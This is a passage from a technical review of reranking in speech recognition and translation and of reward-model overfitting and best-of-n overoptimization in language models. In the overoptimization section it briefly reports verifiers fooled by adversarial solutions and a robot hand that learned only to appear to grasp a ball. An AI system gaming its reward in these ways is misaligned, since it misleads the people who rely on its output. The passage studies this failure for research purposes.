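Here p is the probability that the scorer gives to the transcript, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used σ = 0.5, so w cannot exceed 0.25. An n-gram that occurs in the best transcripts of 100 utterances and in none of their rivals could have a weight of up to 25. The penalty therefore limits each weight according to how much evidence supports it. Roark and colleagues (2006) mention a 1998 experiment that used the likelihood method without a penalty and gained nothing, and they consider the missing penalty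 a likely reason.

The perceptron has no such penalty, so early stopping and weight averaging are used to limit overfitting. Roark and colleagues chose when to stop by measuring word error rate on 20,854 utterances kept out of training. The algorithm also leaves most n-grams without a weight, because it updates only those in the best transcript and the wrongly chosen one.

### What the mathematical bounds promise

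The bound on the perceptron's mistakes, R²/δ², helps explain why having so many features and candidates need not be a problem. As before, δ is the margin that some weight vector U of length 1 achieves, and R is the largest distance between the feature vectors. In *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (2002), Collins extended the bound from ordinary classification to lists of candidates. At each mistake, the algorithm adds Φ(x, y*) − Φ(x, z) to the weights w, where y* is the best candidate and z is the one it wrongly chose.

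By the definition of the margin, each of these additions raises w · U by at least δ. After k mistakes,

w · U ≥ kδ

Each addition also raises the squared length of w by at most R². It would raise it by more only if y* already had a higher score than z, and then the algorithm would not have chosen z. So

‖w‖² ≤ kR²

Since U has length 1, w · U cannot be greater than ‖w‖. Therefore kδ ≤ R√k, so k ≤ R²/δ². The argument involves only the best candidate and the one chosen by mistake, so the number of other candidates on the list doesn't matter.

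The bound also suggests that the 50 weak features may have caused trouble by increasing R. If each feature differs by at most 1 between two candidates, R² is at most 20 with 20 features and 56 with 56. If the extra features do not improve the margin, the limit on the number of mistakes is then 2.8 times as high, which fits the slow convergence. Shen and colleagues thought instead that too many weak features make it impossible to split the lists into good and bad translations, but extra features cannot do this by themselves, because a scorer can always give them zero weight.

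Real data are seldom perfectly separable. For this case, Collins measures how far each training example i falls short of the margin δ and calls the shortfall εᵢ, which is zero if the example reaches the margin. With D = √(Σ εᵢ²), the number of mistakes in the first pass is at most

(R + D)²/δ²

so a few hopeless utterances raise the limit without making it useless.

A further result limits the probability of error on new data for the "voted" perceptron, in which every weight vector from the first pass votes on the output. (Averaging the weights approximates this.) After training on n examples, the probability of a wrong choice on a new one is at most 2/(n + 1) times the expected value of the smallest such limit. If this value is 10,000, the probability of a mistake is at most 7.2% with 276,726 training examples. With 993 examples, the formula gives 20, which isn't a useful limit because no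 probability is greater than 1.

Large-margin methods, such as support vector machines, look for the weights that separate the training examples by the widest margin. Under the same assumptions, the best bounds Roark and colleagues knew of for these methods contain the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a list of 1,000 candidates, the natural logarithm is 6.9. For a lattice, the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the utterance, so the logarithm grows linearly. A lattice with two choices at each of 40 words has about 10¹² paths, which gives a logarithm of 28.

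The missing logarithm does not mean that the perceptron overfits less in practice, because these bounds are upper limits and the true error can be far below them. In the speech experiments, regularized likelihood training, which is closely related to large-margin methods, did better than the perceptron. Neither kind of bound guarantees a low error rate, because the margin may be tiny. Both kinds also count every wrong choice equally, whether the chosen transcript has one extra error or ten. Most importantly, the results for new data assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. If the lists used in training are distributed differently from those the scorer later ranks, the guarantee no longer applies, however many training examples there are.

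### Training lists that are too good

The obvious way of making training lists for a speech reranker violates this assumption. The reranker and the recogniser both need recordings with correct transcripts for training. If researchers use the same recordings for both, the recogniser's language model has already been trained on the correct transcript of every utterance in the reranker's training lists.

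In the example from the background section, the correct transcript D ("the letters from the bank were late again") had a baseline score of −42.6 and came last of four. Suppose the language model had been trained on this sentence and D's score rose to −38.0. D would then come first, so the perceptron would have no mistake to correct and its weights would stay the same. On a new recording, the recogniser would again score "bank was" higher, and the scorer would not have been trained to correct the error.

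Roark and colleagues avoided this with a form of cross-validation. Their training data was 276,726 utterances (about 3 million words) from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. They divided the utterances into 28 parts. For each part, they trained a trigram language model on the transcripts of the other 27 and used it to produce the lattices for that part. They then trained one perceptron on all the lattices and tested it on 6,081 new sentences.

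With the precaution, the perceptron reduced word error rate from 39.2% to 37.9%. It brought no improvement when the language model was trained on all the transcripts. A badly chosen weight for the baseline score is unlikely to be the reason, because five weights from 0.5 to 8 were tested. With the precaution, every weight from 1 to 8 came within 0.3 points of the best result.

The match was still incomplete because the acoustic model was trained on all the recordings. Training a separate acoustic model for each part is hard, and Roark and colleagues judged that language models are much more prone to overfitting.

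These lists matter so much because the scorer learns which mistakes a particular recogniser tends to make. The word pair "the of" rarely occurs in ordinary text, so a language model trained on text gives it a low probability. But text alone cannot show that the recogniser produces the pair too often. The reranker can learn this from the lattices and give the pair a negative weight. If the training lattices contain too few of the recogniser's usual mistakes, the reranker has little to learn.

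When Roark and colleagues used the human transcript as the target instead of the best path in the lattice, the best result was 0.4 points worse and depended much more on the weight of the baseline score. A likely reason is that the human transcript can contain words missing from the lattice, so the perceptron raises the weights of n-grams that no candidate contains.

### When the baseline system changes

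The perceptron's gain shrank from 1.3 to 0.5 points after the recogniser's rescoring pass with a six-gram model. Roark and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch, since the perceptron had not been trained on rescored lattices. But the six-gram model may also have already corrected some of the same errors. Results in their 2006 paper give some support to this second explanation. The perceptron for the rescoring pass had 974,159 n-grams instead of 1.4 million, so it was apparently trained separately on rescored lattices, but its gain on the same test set was still 0.5 points.

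A later change to the recogniser gives better evidence of mismatch. The training lattices came from triphone acoustic models, which represent each speech sound together with one neighbour on either side. The final pass of the full system could also use pentaphone models, which take in two neighbours on either side. Roark and colleagues tested the regularized likelihood scorer at each stage on the 2003 set:

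| Recogniser | Word error rate without the scorer | With the scorer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 38.2% | 36.5% | 1.7 |
| After rescoring with the six-gram model | 36.4% | 35.5% | 0.9 |
| Full system, triphone models | 28.9% | 28.0% | 0.9 |
| Full system, pentaphone models | 27.4% | 26.9% | 0.5 |

Between the second and third rows, the recogniser improved by 7.5 points and the scorer's gain stayed the same. Between the third and fourth, the recogniser improved by only 1.5 points, but the scorer's gain fell by almost half. A mismatch would explain this pattern better than a stronger baseline alone. The full system also adapted its acoustic models to each speaker, unlike the system that made the training lattices, but this difference seems to have mattered little. So some changes to a baseline system affect the scorer much more than others, and the size of the improvement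 does not predict which.

The programs that compute the features can also introduce mismatch. At the translation workshop, Och and colleagues labelled parts of speech with a tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. One machine translation began "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", which has no verb. The tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb because a verb was likely in that position. A feature that checks whether a translation contains a verb would therefore have the wrong value for the verbless translations it was meant to catch. For speech, Collins and colleagues used a tagger and a parser trained on Switchboard conversations, and grammatical features gave a small but statistically significant gain. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the better match was the reason.

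### Reward models and newer language models

Reward models often have billions of weights, many more than these rerankers, and they learn from human comparisons, which are expensive. But developers usually start with a trained language model, so the number of weights is again a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. Inconsistent judgements are a more specific concern. Suppose that 75% of people prefer the better-liked answer in every pair, and that one person judges each pair. About a quarter of the recorded choices then go against the majority. A large network can memorize every recorded choice, but no scorer can predict more than 75% of new choices on average. Agreement far above 75% on the training pairs would mean that the reward model had learned accidents of the training data.

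Reward models can have a problem similar to the one with the naive speech lattices. Developers often train a language model to imitate good answers before they collect comparisons. If they use the same requests for both steps, the model's answers in the comparisons may be unusually good, and the reward model's training data will then contain too few of the mistakes the language model makes on new requests. Using separate requests for the two steps avoids this, much as the 28-way split did.

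Even when the language model stays the same, the answers used to train a reward model can differ from those it selects in use. If the training pairs are random draws, an answer from the top 0.1% by reward appears in only about one pair in 500. With n = 1,000, the selected answer typically comes from about this range, so the training data contains few answers like the ones the reward model will select. The speech perceptron has less of this problem because every correction involves the candidate it currently scores highest. To train a reward model in a similar way, developers would have to ask people to judge its highest-scoring answers, retrain it and repeat.

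The gap widens when developers improve the language model but keep the old reward model. The improved language model may write longer answers or make mistakes that are harder to spot, and the old comparisons contain few examples of these. Developers who train a language model in several rounds therefore often collect comparisons of the latest version's answers and retrain the reward model on them. A larger reward model or another language model can compare these answers more cheaply than people can, but the retrained reward model may then learn the judge's mistakes.

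Experiments with rerankers suggest that developers should add the new comparisons to the old ones instead of replacing them. Gimpel and colleagues trained a translation reranker on varied lists, and it also worked well on ordinary ones, so broad training data can be more useful than data that exactly matches the current system. Whether this holds for reward models depends on how far the new answers fall outside the range of the old ones.

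Developers can tell overfitting from mismatch with a few hundred new judgements. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 80% of its training pairs, 72% of new pairs from the same language model, and 64% of pairs from a newer one. The first drop of 8 points is overfitting, and more comparisons of the original model's answers would reduce it. The second drop may be mismatch, which calls for comparisons of the newer model's answers. But if the newer model's answers are closer in quality, people will also disagree more among themselves, and part of the second drop would occur with any scorer. Measuring that part requires several people to judge each pair.

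## When stronger selection lowers quality

A scorer that does well on new data can still select poor candidates from a long list. Overoptimization means selecting so strongly by an imperfect scorer that the scores of the chosen candidates keep rising while their true quality falls. Researchers call the score used for selection the proxy reward, and the measure that stands for true quality in their experiment the gold reward.

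Unlike overfitting, overoptimization can occur even when a scorer is as accurate on new data of the same kind as on its training data. This accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of candidates. A scorer may rank almost all of those pairs correctly and still be wrong about the few candidates with the most extreme scores, which are the ones selected from a long list.

A simulation in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect. A system has 24 possible answers. Sixteen are common, making up 96% of all draws, and each succeeds between 55% and 85% of the time. The other eight are rare and succeed only 5% to 25% of the time. A common answer's score equals its success rate, but a rare answer's score is 0.65 too high. The scorer ranks 94% of random pairs of different answers correctly, and it would do equally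 well on any amount of new data. A single draw succeeds 67.8% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8 draws raises the success rate to 74.9%, but choosing from 256 lowers it to 29%, because 92% of sets of 256 draws contain at least one of the two rare answers that score higher than every common one.

Both failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as the special case of Goodhart's law in which the target is the score on a finite set of examples.

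### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers usually compare different amounts of selection by the KL divergence between the returned answers and the language model's ordinary ones. If π(y) is the probability that the language model writes answer y, and πₙ(y) is the probability that best-of-n sampling returns it, then

KL = Σ πₙ(y) · log(πₙ(y) / π(y)), summed over all answers y

The KL divergence is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability with selection to its probability without selection. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

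For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends almost entirely on n. As before, let u be an answer's rank, the share of the model's answers to the same request that score lower. Without ties, random answers have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. The density of its rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, while the density for a single random answer is 1. So selection makes an answer of rank u more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and

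KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

where E is the average over the answers that best-of-n sampling returns. To find E[log u], note that −log u is greater than t exactly when u is less than e^(−t), which has probability e^(−nt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[log u] = −1/n and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. At n = 1,000, selection multiplies the probability of a returned answer by a geometric mean of about 370.

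Many papers treated this formula as exact, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when the same answer seldom appears twice among the n draws, as with long answers but not short factual ones. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ equal to one in a billion, that bound is 0.002 nats.

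Beirami and colleagues also showed that the chosen answer outscores a fresh random one with probability at most n/(n + 1). This limit is 99.0% for n = 100 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Over the same range, the KL divergence grows from 3.6 to 5.9 nats. Past n = 100, the chosen answer's rank can hardly improve, even by the scorer's own measure, but the returned answers keep moving away from the ordinary ones.

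That movement matters because the scorer was trained mostly on ordinary answers. When Stiennon and colleagues retrained a language model with a reward model, they subtracted a KL divergence penalty from the reward, partly to stop the model from writing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training.

### Measured declines in 2021 and 2022

Stronger selection lowered quality in an early experiment with language models on math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. They trained a language model on written solutions, drew 100 new solutions to each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.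 For each new problem, the system returned the sampled solution with the highest estimate.

With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of problems solved rose as the list grew to 400 solutions, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search was more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". This is plausible partly because some training solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning, and the verifier learned to count them as correct. A small verifier with a large solution-writing model also did much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that verifiers often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

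The same experiments also showed what looks like ordinary overfitting. With few training problems, the verifier did not help, and Cobbe and colleagues thought it was memorizing the right answers. Adding training problems fixed this. The decline beyond 400 solutions, in contrast, appeared when the list grew and the verifier stayed the same.

A program can count right answers in mathematics, but only people can judge the true quality of answers to open-ended requests, and plotting quality over thousands of values of n would take a huge number of judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters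 generated the answers, a small reward model chose the best of n, and the gold model scored the choice.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

gold reward = d · (α − βd)

where a random answer has an average reward of 0, and α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fitted for each proxy. They chose this form after looking at results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it at up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well.

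The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is gone. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and two values of β:

| n | KL, nats | d | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
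| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes a list of about 147 answers. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million answers. Tests of this better scorer on lists of up to 60,000 answers would show only a rising curve. The peak is also broad. With β = 0.25, the gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum from about n = 30 to n = 1,080, so a curve that looks flat may be close to declining.

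Random scoring error that is normally distributed and independent of quality cannot explain the fall. As in the Gaussian model of selection, such noise makes gains smaller than the scores suggest but never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues use it to explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward from the start, but they attribute the fall mainly to errors that appear outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen language models trained against a reward model give very long answers where a short one would have been better. Their fit does not prove this explanation, since noise with a different distribution could also make quality fall.

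β was smaller for larger proxies, declining roughly with the logarithm of their number of parameters. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training it once on four times as many comparisons raised the reward substantially. With a larger language model of 6 billion parameters, selection improved the answers less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

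Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons to withstand selection equally well, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data, and they found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss may therefore help a developer choose between proxies, but it does not show the n at which a proxy's choices start to get worse.

Quality could decline more than this with human judges. The gold model and the proxies came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also treats the gold model's judgement as correct by definition, whereas people can misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

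### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proved a bound that supplies one. The achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence.

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any function f of an answer, the average of f after selection is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before selection. Let f be t(q − μ), where q is the answer's quality, μ is the mean quality and t is any positive number. If q has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

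gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for selection. This minimum also limits the early slope α in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. They scaled the gold rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so if the rewards were normally distributed, α could not exceed √2, or about 1.41.

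M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p is relevant to a given request. The comparisons provide no information about the quality of any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Even if the quality of every compared answer were known exactly, the gain would be at most that of picking the best of about 2pM answers, which cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

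These limits explain why gains stop but not why quality falls. In the proof that a scorer can come close to the limit, each answer's score is its expected quality given the comparisons. An answer gets the average score if the comparisons give no information about it. The chosen answers are on average exactly as good as their scores, so their average quality cannot fall while the scores rise. Real reward models can be overoptimized because some of their scores are higher than the data justify.

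The proofs also leave a wide range for the best n. If M = 300,000 and every answer is relevant, the gain that Aouad and colleagues guarantee stops growing at about 6.7 nats (n = 2,100), while their upper limit on the gain stops growing at 13.3 nats (n = 1.6 million). The law is therefore more useful for predicting how the gain grows with the amount of data than for choosing a list length.

In their experiments, the law held when comparisons were noisy. Sampling the gold model's choices with Bradley–Terry probabilities changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the curve in √(log M) still fitted the smaller proxies' results well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in log M fitted about equally well. For proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noise-free comparisons, the √(log M) curve fitted significantly better.

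The researchers needed the gold model to find the best n for each point on these curves. A developer without such a model may choose an n that is too small or too large.

### Rising scores and falling accuracy in 2026

Overoptimization still occurs with recent language models. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues published GSM8K results for three small language models and two public reward models. They drew 512 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems, so they could compute best-of-n accuracy at every n of interest. The table shows how accuracy changed when the program chose from 256 solutions instead of returning a random one.

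| Language model | Change with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer | Change with Skywork, a 1.7-billion-parameter scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

With OASST, the average score rose with n for all three language models, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Gemma gained 4.8 points with shorter lists but only 4.2 at n = 256. Llama gained 0.3 points with shorter lists and lost accuracy at n = 256. Qwen did no better at any n than with a single answer. Where accuracy fell below that of a single answer, the loss was small, but a user generating 256 solutions would get a slightly worse one than the first.

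The two scorers are similar in size, so size does not explain the difference between them. The quality of the language model also matters, because an error by OASST can do less damage when most candidates are wrong, as with a weak language model, than when most are right.

Ordinary records of a system's answers contain little information about this problem. Schweisthal and colleagues assumed that a developer has 3,973 requests, each with one random answer of known correctness. To estimate the accuracy of best-of-256 sampling from these records, the developer has to give most weight to the answers that the method would probably choose. Few random answers qualify, so the effective sample size is only about 25.

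*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) presents evidence that scorers fail more often outside their training data. At each step, their program used a verifier to score several partial solutions, then kept the most promising and dropped the rest, instead of choosing among finished solutions. When they increased the number of partial solutions at the first choice, the verifier's success in keeping a usable one rose slightly, levelled off or fell. With one type of verifier, 77% to 89% of failed searches had discarded every usable partial solution at some step.

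Yu and colleagues found that, on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, coverage was 23.9 points lower for 32 solutions from this search than for 32 independent samples. When they left this level out of the training data, the gap grew to 32.8 points. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation for falling gold reward, although coverage counts a correct solution even if a program might not choose it.

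### Whether rerankers had the same problem

The published curves for reranking mostly flatten instead of falling. In the test with the longest lists, Hasan and colleagues used up to 100,000 translations per sentence, and BLEU levelled off at around 10,000. They also tuned the weights on the first part of each list and then let the program choose from all 100,000 translations, which should have exposed any serious errors the scorer made on lower-ranked translations. The extra translations did not improve BLEU, but they did not sharply lower it.

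The nearest case is a feature that failed at the 2003 translation workshop. Och and colleagues hoped that a statistical parser would favour grammatical translations. They added the logarithm of the parse probability to the baseline features and tuned the weights again, and BLEU seemed to get significantly worse. When they looked for the reason, they found that the parser not only preferred machine output to human translations but also rated the system's first choices above the oracle candidates:

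| Sentences | Average log-probability of the parse |
|---|---|
| The system's first choices | −147.2 |
| Oracle candidates from the lists | −148.5 |
| Human translations | −154.9 |

The parser ranked the three sets in the reverse order of their quality. Och and colleagues tried to correct for the more predictable wording of machine output by dividing the parse probability by the probability of the individual words, but this did not improve BLEU either.

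The parser score resembles a bad proxy reward, since it depended on how common the words were as well as on grammar. However, stronger selection by this score would probably have lowered quality from the start, as selection by OASST did with Qwen, rather than raising it first, because the parser already scored the system's first choices above better candidates on the same lists. Overfitting may also have contributed. Tuning could have given the parser feature a weight of zero, so the chosen weight must have looked useful on the development data, unless the search for weights failed.

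Several differences could explain why reranking curves did not fall as the GSM8K verifier's curve did. One is how candidates enter the list. On an n-best list, the scorer can choose a strange translation only if the baseline also ranked it highly. Random sampling does not filter candidates this way, so unusual answers enter the list as often as the language model generates them. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, because the verifier's results got worse after 400 solutions, while the translation lists were up to 250 times as long.

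Rerankers for translation also had simple scorers, often with only a dozen or so weights. A weighted sum can go wrong in fewer ways than a large neural network, but simplicity alone gives little protection against overoptimization. Among the neural proxies that Gao and colleagues tested, the smaller ones overoptimized more, and the parser shows that a single bad feature can do damage. The way researchers set the weights probably helped more than simplicity did. Minimum error rate training measures the quality of the translations that the weights select from the development lists, so it rejects weights that put bad translations at the top. Training a reward model on random pairs doesn't include this check.

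Some declines may have escaped notice, because translation researchers generally tuned and tested their scorers with the same measure. If a reranker had favoured translations that scored well on BLEU but read badly, BLEU on the test set would still have risen, and detecting the fall in quality would have required human judges. The split-reference oracle had already shown that a large part of a BLEU gain can disappear when the translations are scored against other references.

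The tests may also have stopped too early. A curve like the one Gao and colleagues found is nearly flat over a wide range around its peak, and the development score in the experiment by Hasan and colleagues hardly changed beyond 10,000 candidates. The score may have been near a peak, but it would also have levelled off if the additional candidates were rarely selected.

The baseline's own score is a better-supported explanation. Hasan and colleagues kept it in the weighted sum, so a translation far down the list needed a large advantage on the other features to be chosen. Longer lists did lower BLEU when Hildebrand and Vogel pooled several systems' translations without using the systems' own scores. A reward model in best-of-n sampling also works without the baseline's score. However, the two experiments also differed in their systems and features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

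## Using the baseline's score and the agreement among candidates

Rerankers in the early 2000s normally added the baseline system's log-probability to their new features. If β is the weight of this term, the reranker returned

ŷ = argmax [β log p(y | x) + w · Φ(x, y)]

where Φ holds the other features and w their weights. Some researchers tuned β together with the other weights. Roark and colleagues kept it fixed while the perceptron learned the n-gram weights, and got the lowest word error rate with β = 4.

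A speech reranker needed the baseline's score because it was the only feature that depended on the recording. The n-gram counts described only the text of a transcript, so without the baseline's score the reranker would have ranked a fluent transcript above an accurate one. A reward model takes both the request and the answer as input, so it can score how well they fit together. Plain best-of-n sampling therefore ignores the language model's probabilities after sampling the answers, and a very improbable answer can win if the reward model scores it too highly.

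### A penalty on improbable answers

The reranker's rule carries over directly. A program can choose the answer with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β log p(y | x)

where r is the reward. A log-probability is never positive, so the second term is a penalty, and it is larger for less probable answers.

In an invented example, a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the language model can give only three answers. A is short and correct, B is correct and explains each step, and C cites a study that doesn't exist. The reward model overrates C. The table uses β = 1.

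| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward + log-probability | Probability after KL-regularised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.0 | 0.49 | 45.6% |
| B | 39% | 1.5 | 0.56 | 48.8% |
| C | 1% | 3.0 | −1.61 | 5.6% |

Plain best-of-n sampling returns C whenever C is among the draws, which happens 8% of the time with 8 draws and 92% of the time with 256. The penalized rule ranks B highest when β is between 0.41 and 1.16, C when β is smaller, and A when β is larger.

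The last column comes from the objective that developers commonly use when they retrain a language model with a reward model. They look for a new distribution of answers, π, that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where E is the average over answers from π, and KL(π ‖ p) is the KL divergence of π from the original model p. To solve this, define

q(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into

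β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is q. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) trace this solution to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

Taking the logarithm of q and multiplying by β gives

β log q(y) = r(y) + β log p(y) − β log Z

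The last term is the same for every answer, so the answer with the highest reward plus β times log-probability is also the most probable answer under q. The old reranking rule and KL-regularised training therefore rank answers in the same order. But the reranking rule always returns the top answer, B, while a perfectly trained model would still return A 45.6% of the time and C 5.6%.

Whether the score should include a candidate's log-probability also depends on how the candidates were produced. A search puts each output on the n-best list once, however probable it is, so the score has to account for its probability. Random sampling already produces probable outputs more often. Wang and colleagues consider a program that picks one of its draws at random, with chances that depend on a score. To approximate a distribution proportional to p^α · e^(r/β), the score must be r/β + (α − 1) log p.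 For q, α is 1, so the log-probability drops out. A program that added log p anyway would count p twice, and with many draws it would return A 59% of the time, B 41% and C 0.1%.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, tested reward plus β times log-probability on real answers and found only a marginal improvement over plain best-of-n sampling. One difficulty is that, unless β is tiny, differences in log-probability outweigh the reward. For one question about actors who started on Broadway, they report values of −log p from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers, with a standard deviation of 1,039. Longer answers also tend to get a larger penalty, regardless of quality.

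A deeper problem is that the log-probability treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated strings. Suppose the three answers about the stain each come in many wordings, 60 for A, 39 for B and one for C, and every wording has a probability of 1%. The penalty is the same for all 100 strings, so C wins for any β. But 99 of the 100 strings give correct advice, and a program can detect this by comparing the candidates with each other.

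### Choosing the candidate closest to the others

Speech researchers were already comparing candidates in this way, for a different reason. Choosing the most probable transcript minimizes the chance of getting any part of the sentence wrong, but researchers usually report the number of wrong words. In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Automatic Speech Recognition* (2000), Goel and Byrne instead chose the transcript with the lowest expected number of errors:

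ŷ = argmin Σ p(y′ | x) · L(y, y′), where the sum runs over all candidates y′

Here L(y, y′) is the number of word errors in y if y′ is the correct transcript. The sum is called the "Bayes risk" of y. The correct transcript is unknown, so the program counts the errors in y as if each candidate y′ in turn were correct, and weights each count by the baseline's probability for y′.

| Invented candidate | Probability | Expected word errors |
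|---|---|---|
| the meat is fine on Monday | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| they meet at nine on Monday | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| they meet at five on Monday | 0.20 | 2.15 |
| they met at nine on Monday | 0.15 | 2.25 |

The sentence about meat is the most probable, but it differs from each of the others by four words. The minimum-risk choice is "they meet at nine on Monday", which differs by only one word from each of the two candidates below it.

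In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Kumar and Byrne applied the rule to lists of 1,000 translations and described the result as a consensus translation. If the loss L is 0 for an identical translation and 1 for any other, the expected loss of y is 1 − p(y), so the rule returns the most probable candidate, as usual. They consider this loss very harsh because it penalizes a good translation as much as a poor one.

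Kumar and Byrne tried losses based on BLEU, on word errors with and without regard to order, and on parse trees. The choice of loss can matter even when two translations use nearly the same words. In one example, a translation had "guangdong exported high-tech products" where another had "guangdong's high-tech products". Both had a BLEU score of 26.4%, but only the first was a full sentence, and their error rates on the parse-tree measure were 65.4% and 92.3%, respectively. They concluded that researchers could use the method to tune a system for a particular measure of quality without retraining it.

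In *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004) extended the method to speech recognition lattices, which contain too many paths to compare them all. They cut each lattice into short segments and minimized the expected errors in each one. On two sets of telephone conversations, every version they tried produced fewer word errors than choosing the most probable transcript.

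Pooling the 250 best transcripts from each of three Czech recognisers gave a larger gain. The best single recogniser had a word error rate of 29.2%. A weighted vote on each word lowered this by 3.3 points. Minimising expected errors over longer stretches where the vote was uncertain brought the total gain to 3.8 points.

With one recogniser, the gains tend to be small. Shafran and Byrne learned the loss from their recogniser's errors and gained about 1 point over the most probable transcript. About 0.6 of this came from learning the loss, so the gain without the learned loss was roughly 0.4. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR*, note that the decisions are often the same as under the usual rule.

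A short calculation shows one reason. Suppose that candidate a has probability p(a). Going from any candidate y to y′ by way of a can never take fewer word changes than going directly, so

risk(y) − risk(a) ≥ (2p(a) − 1) · L(a, y)

If p(a) is more than one half, the right-hand side is positive for every other candidate, and a wins under both rules. Agreement can therefore change the choice only when the baseline gives no candidate a probability above one half.

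Other researchers measured agreement on parts of a translation and used it as a feature. Zens and Ney (2006), in *N-Gram Posterior Probabilities for Statistical Machine Translation*, added up the probabilities of all translations on a list of 10,000 that contain a given word sequence, counting repetitions within a translation. In the example about Monday, "at" gets 0.60 and "at nine" gets 0.40, so the probability of "nine" after "at" is 0.40/0.60, or 67%, and the probability of "five" is 33%. These probabilities form a small language model for one sentence, built entirely from its n-best list. Zens and Ney added the model's log-probability per word to the baseline's features, with a tuned weight. They did the same for sentence length, adding up the probabilities of all candidates with the same number of words.

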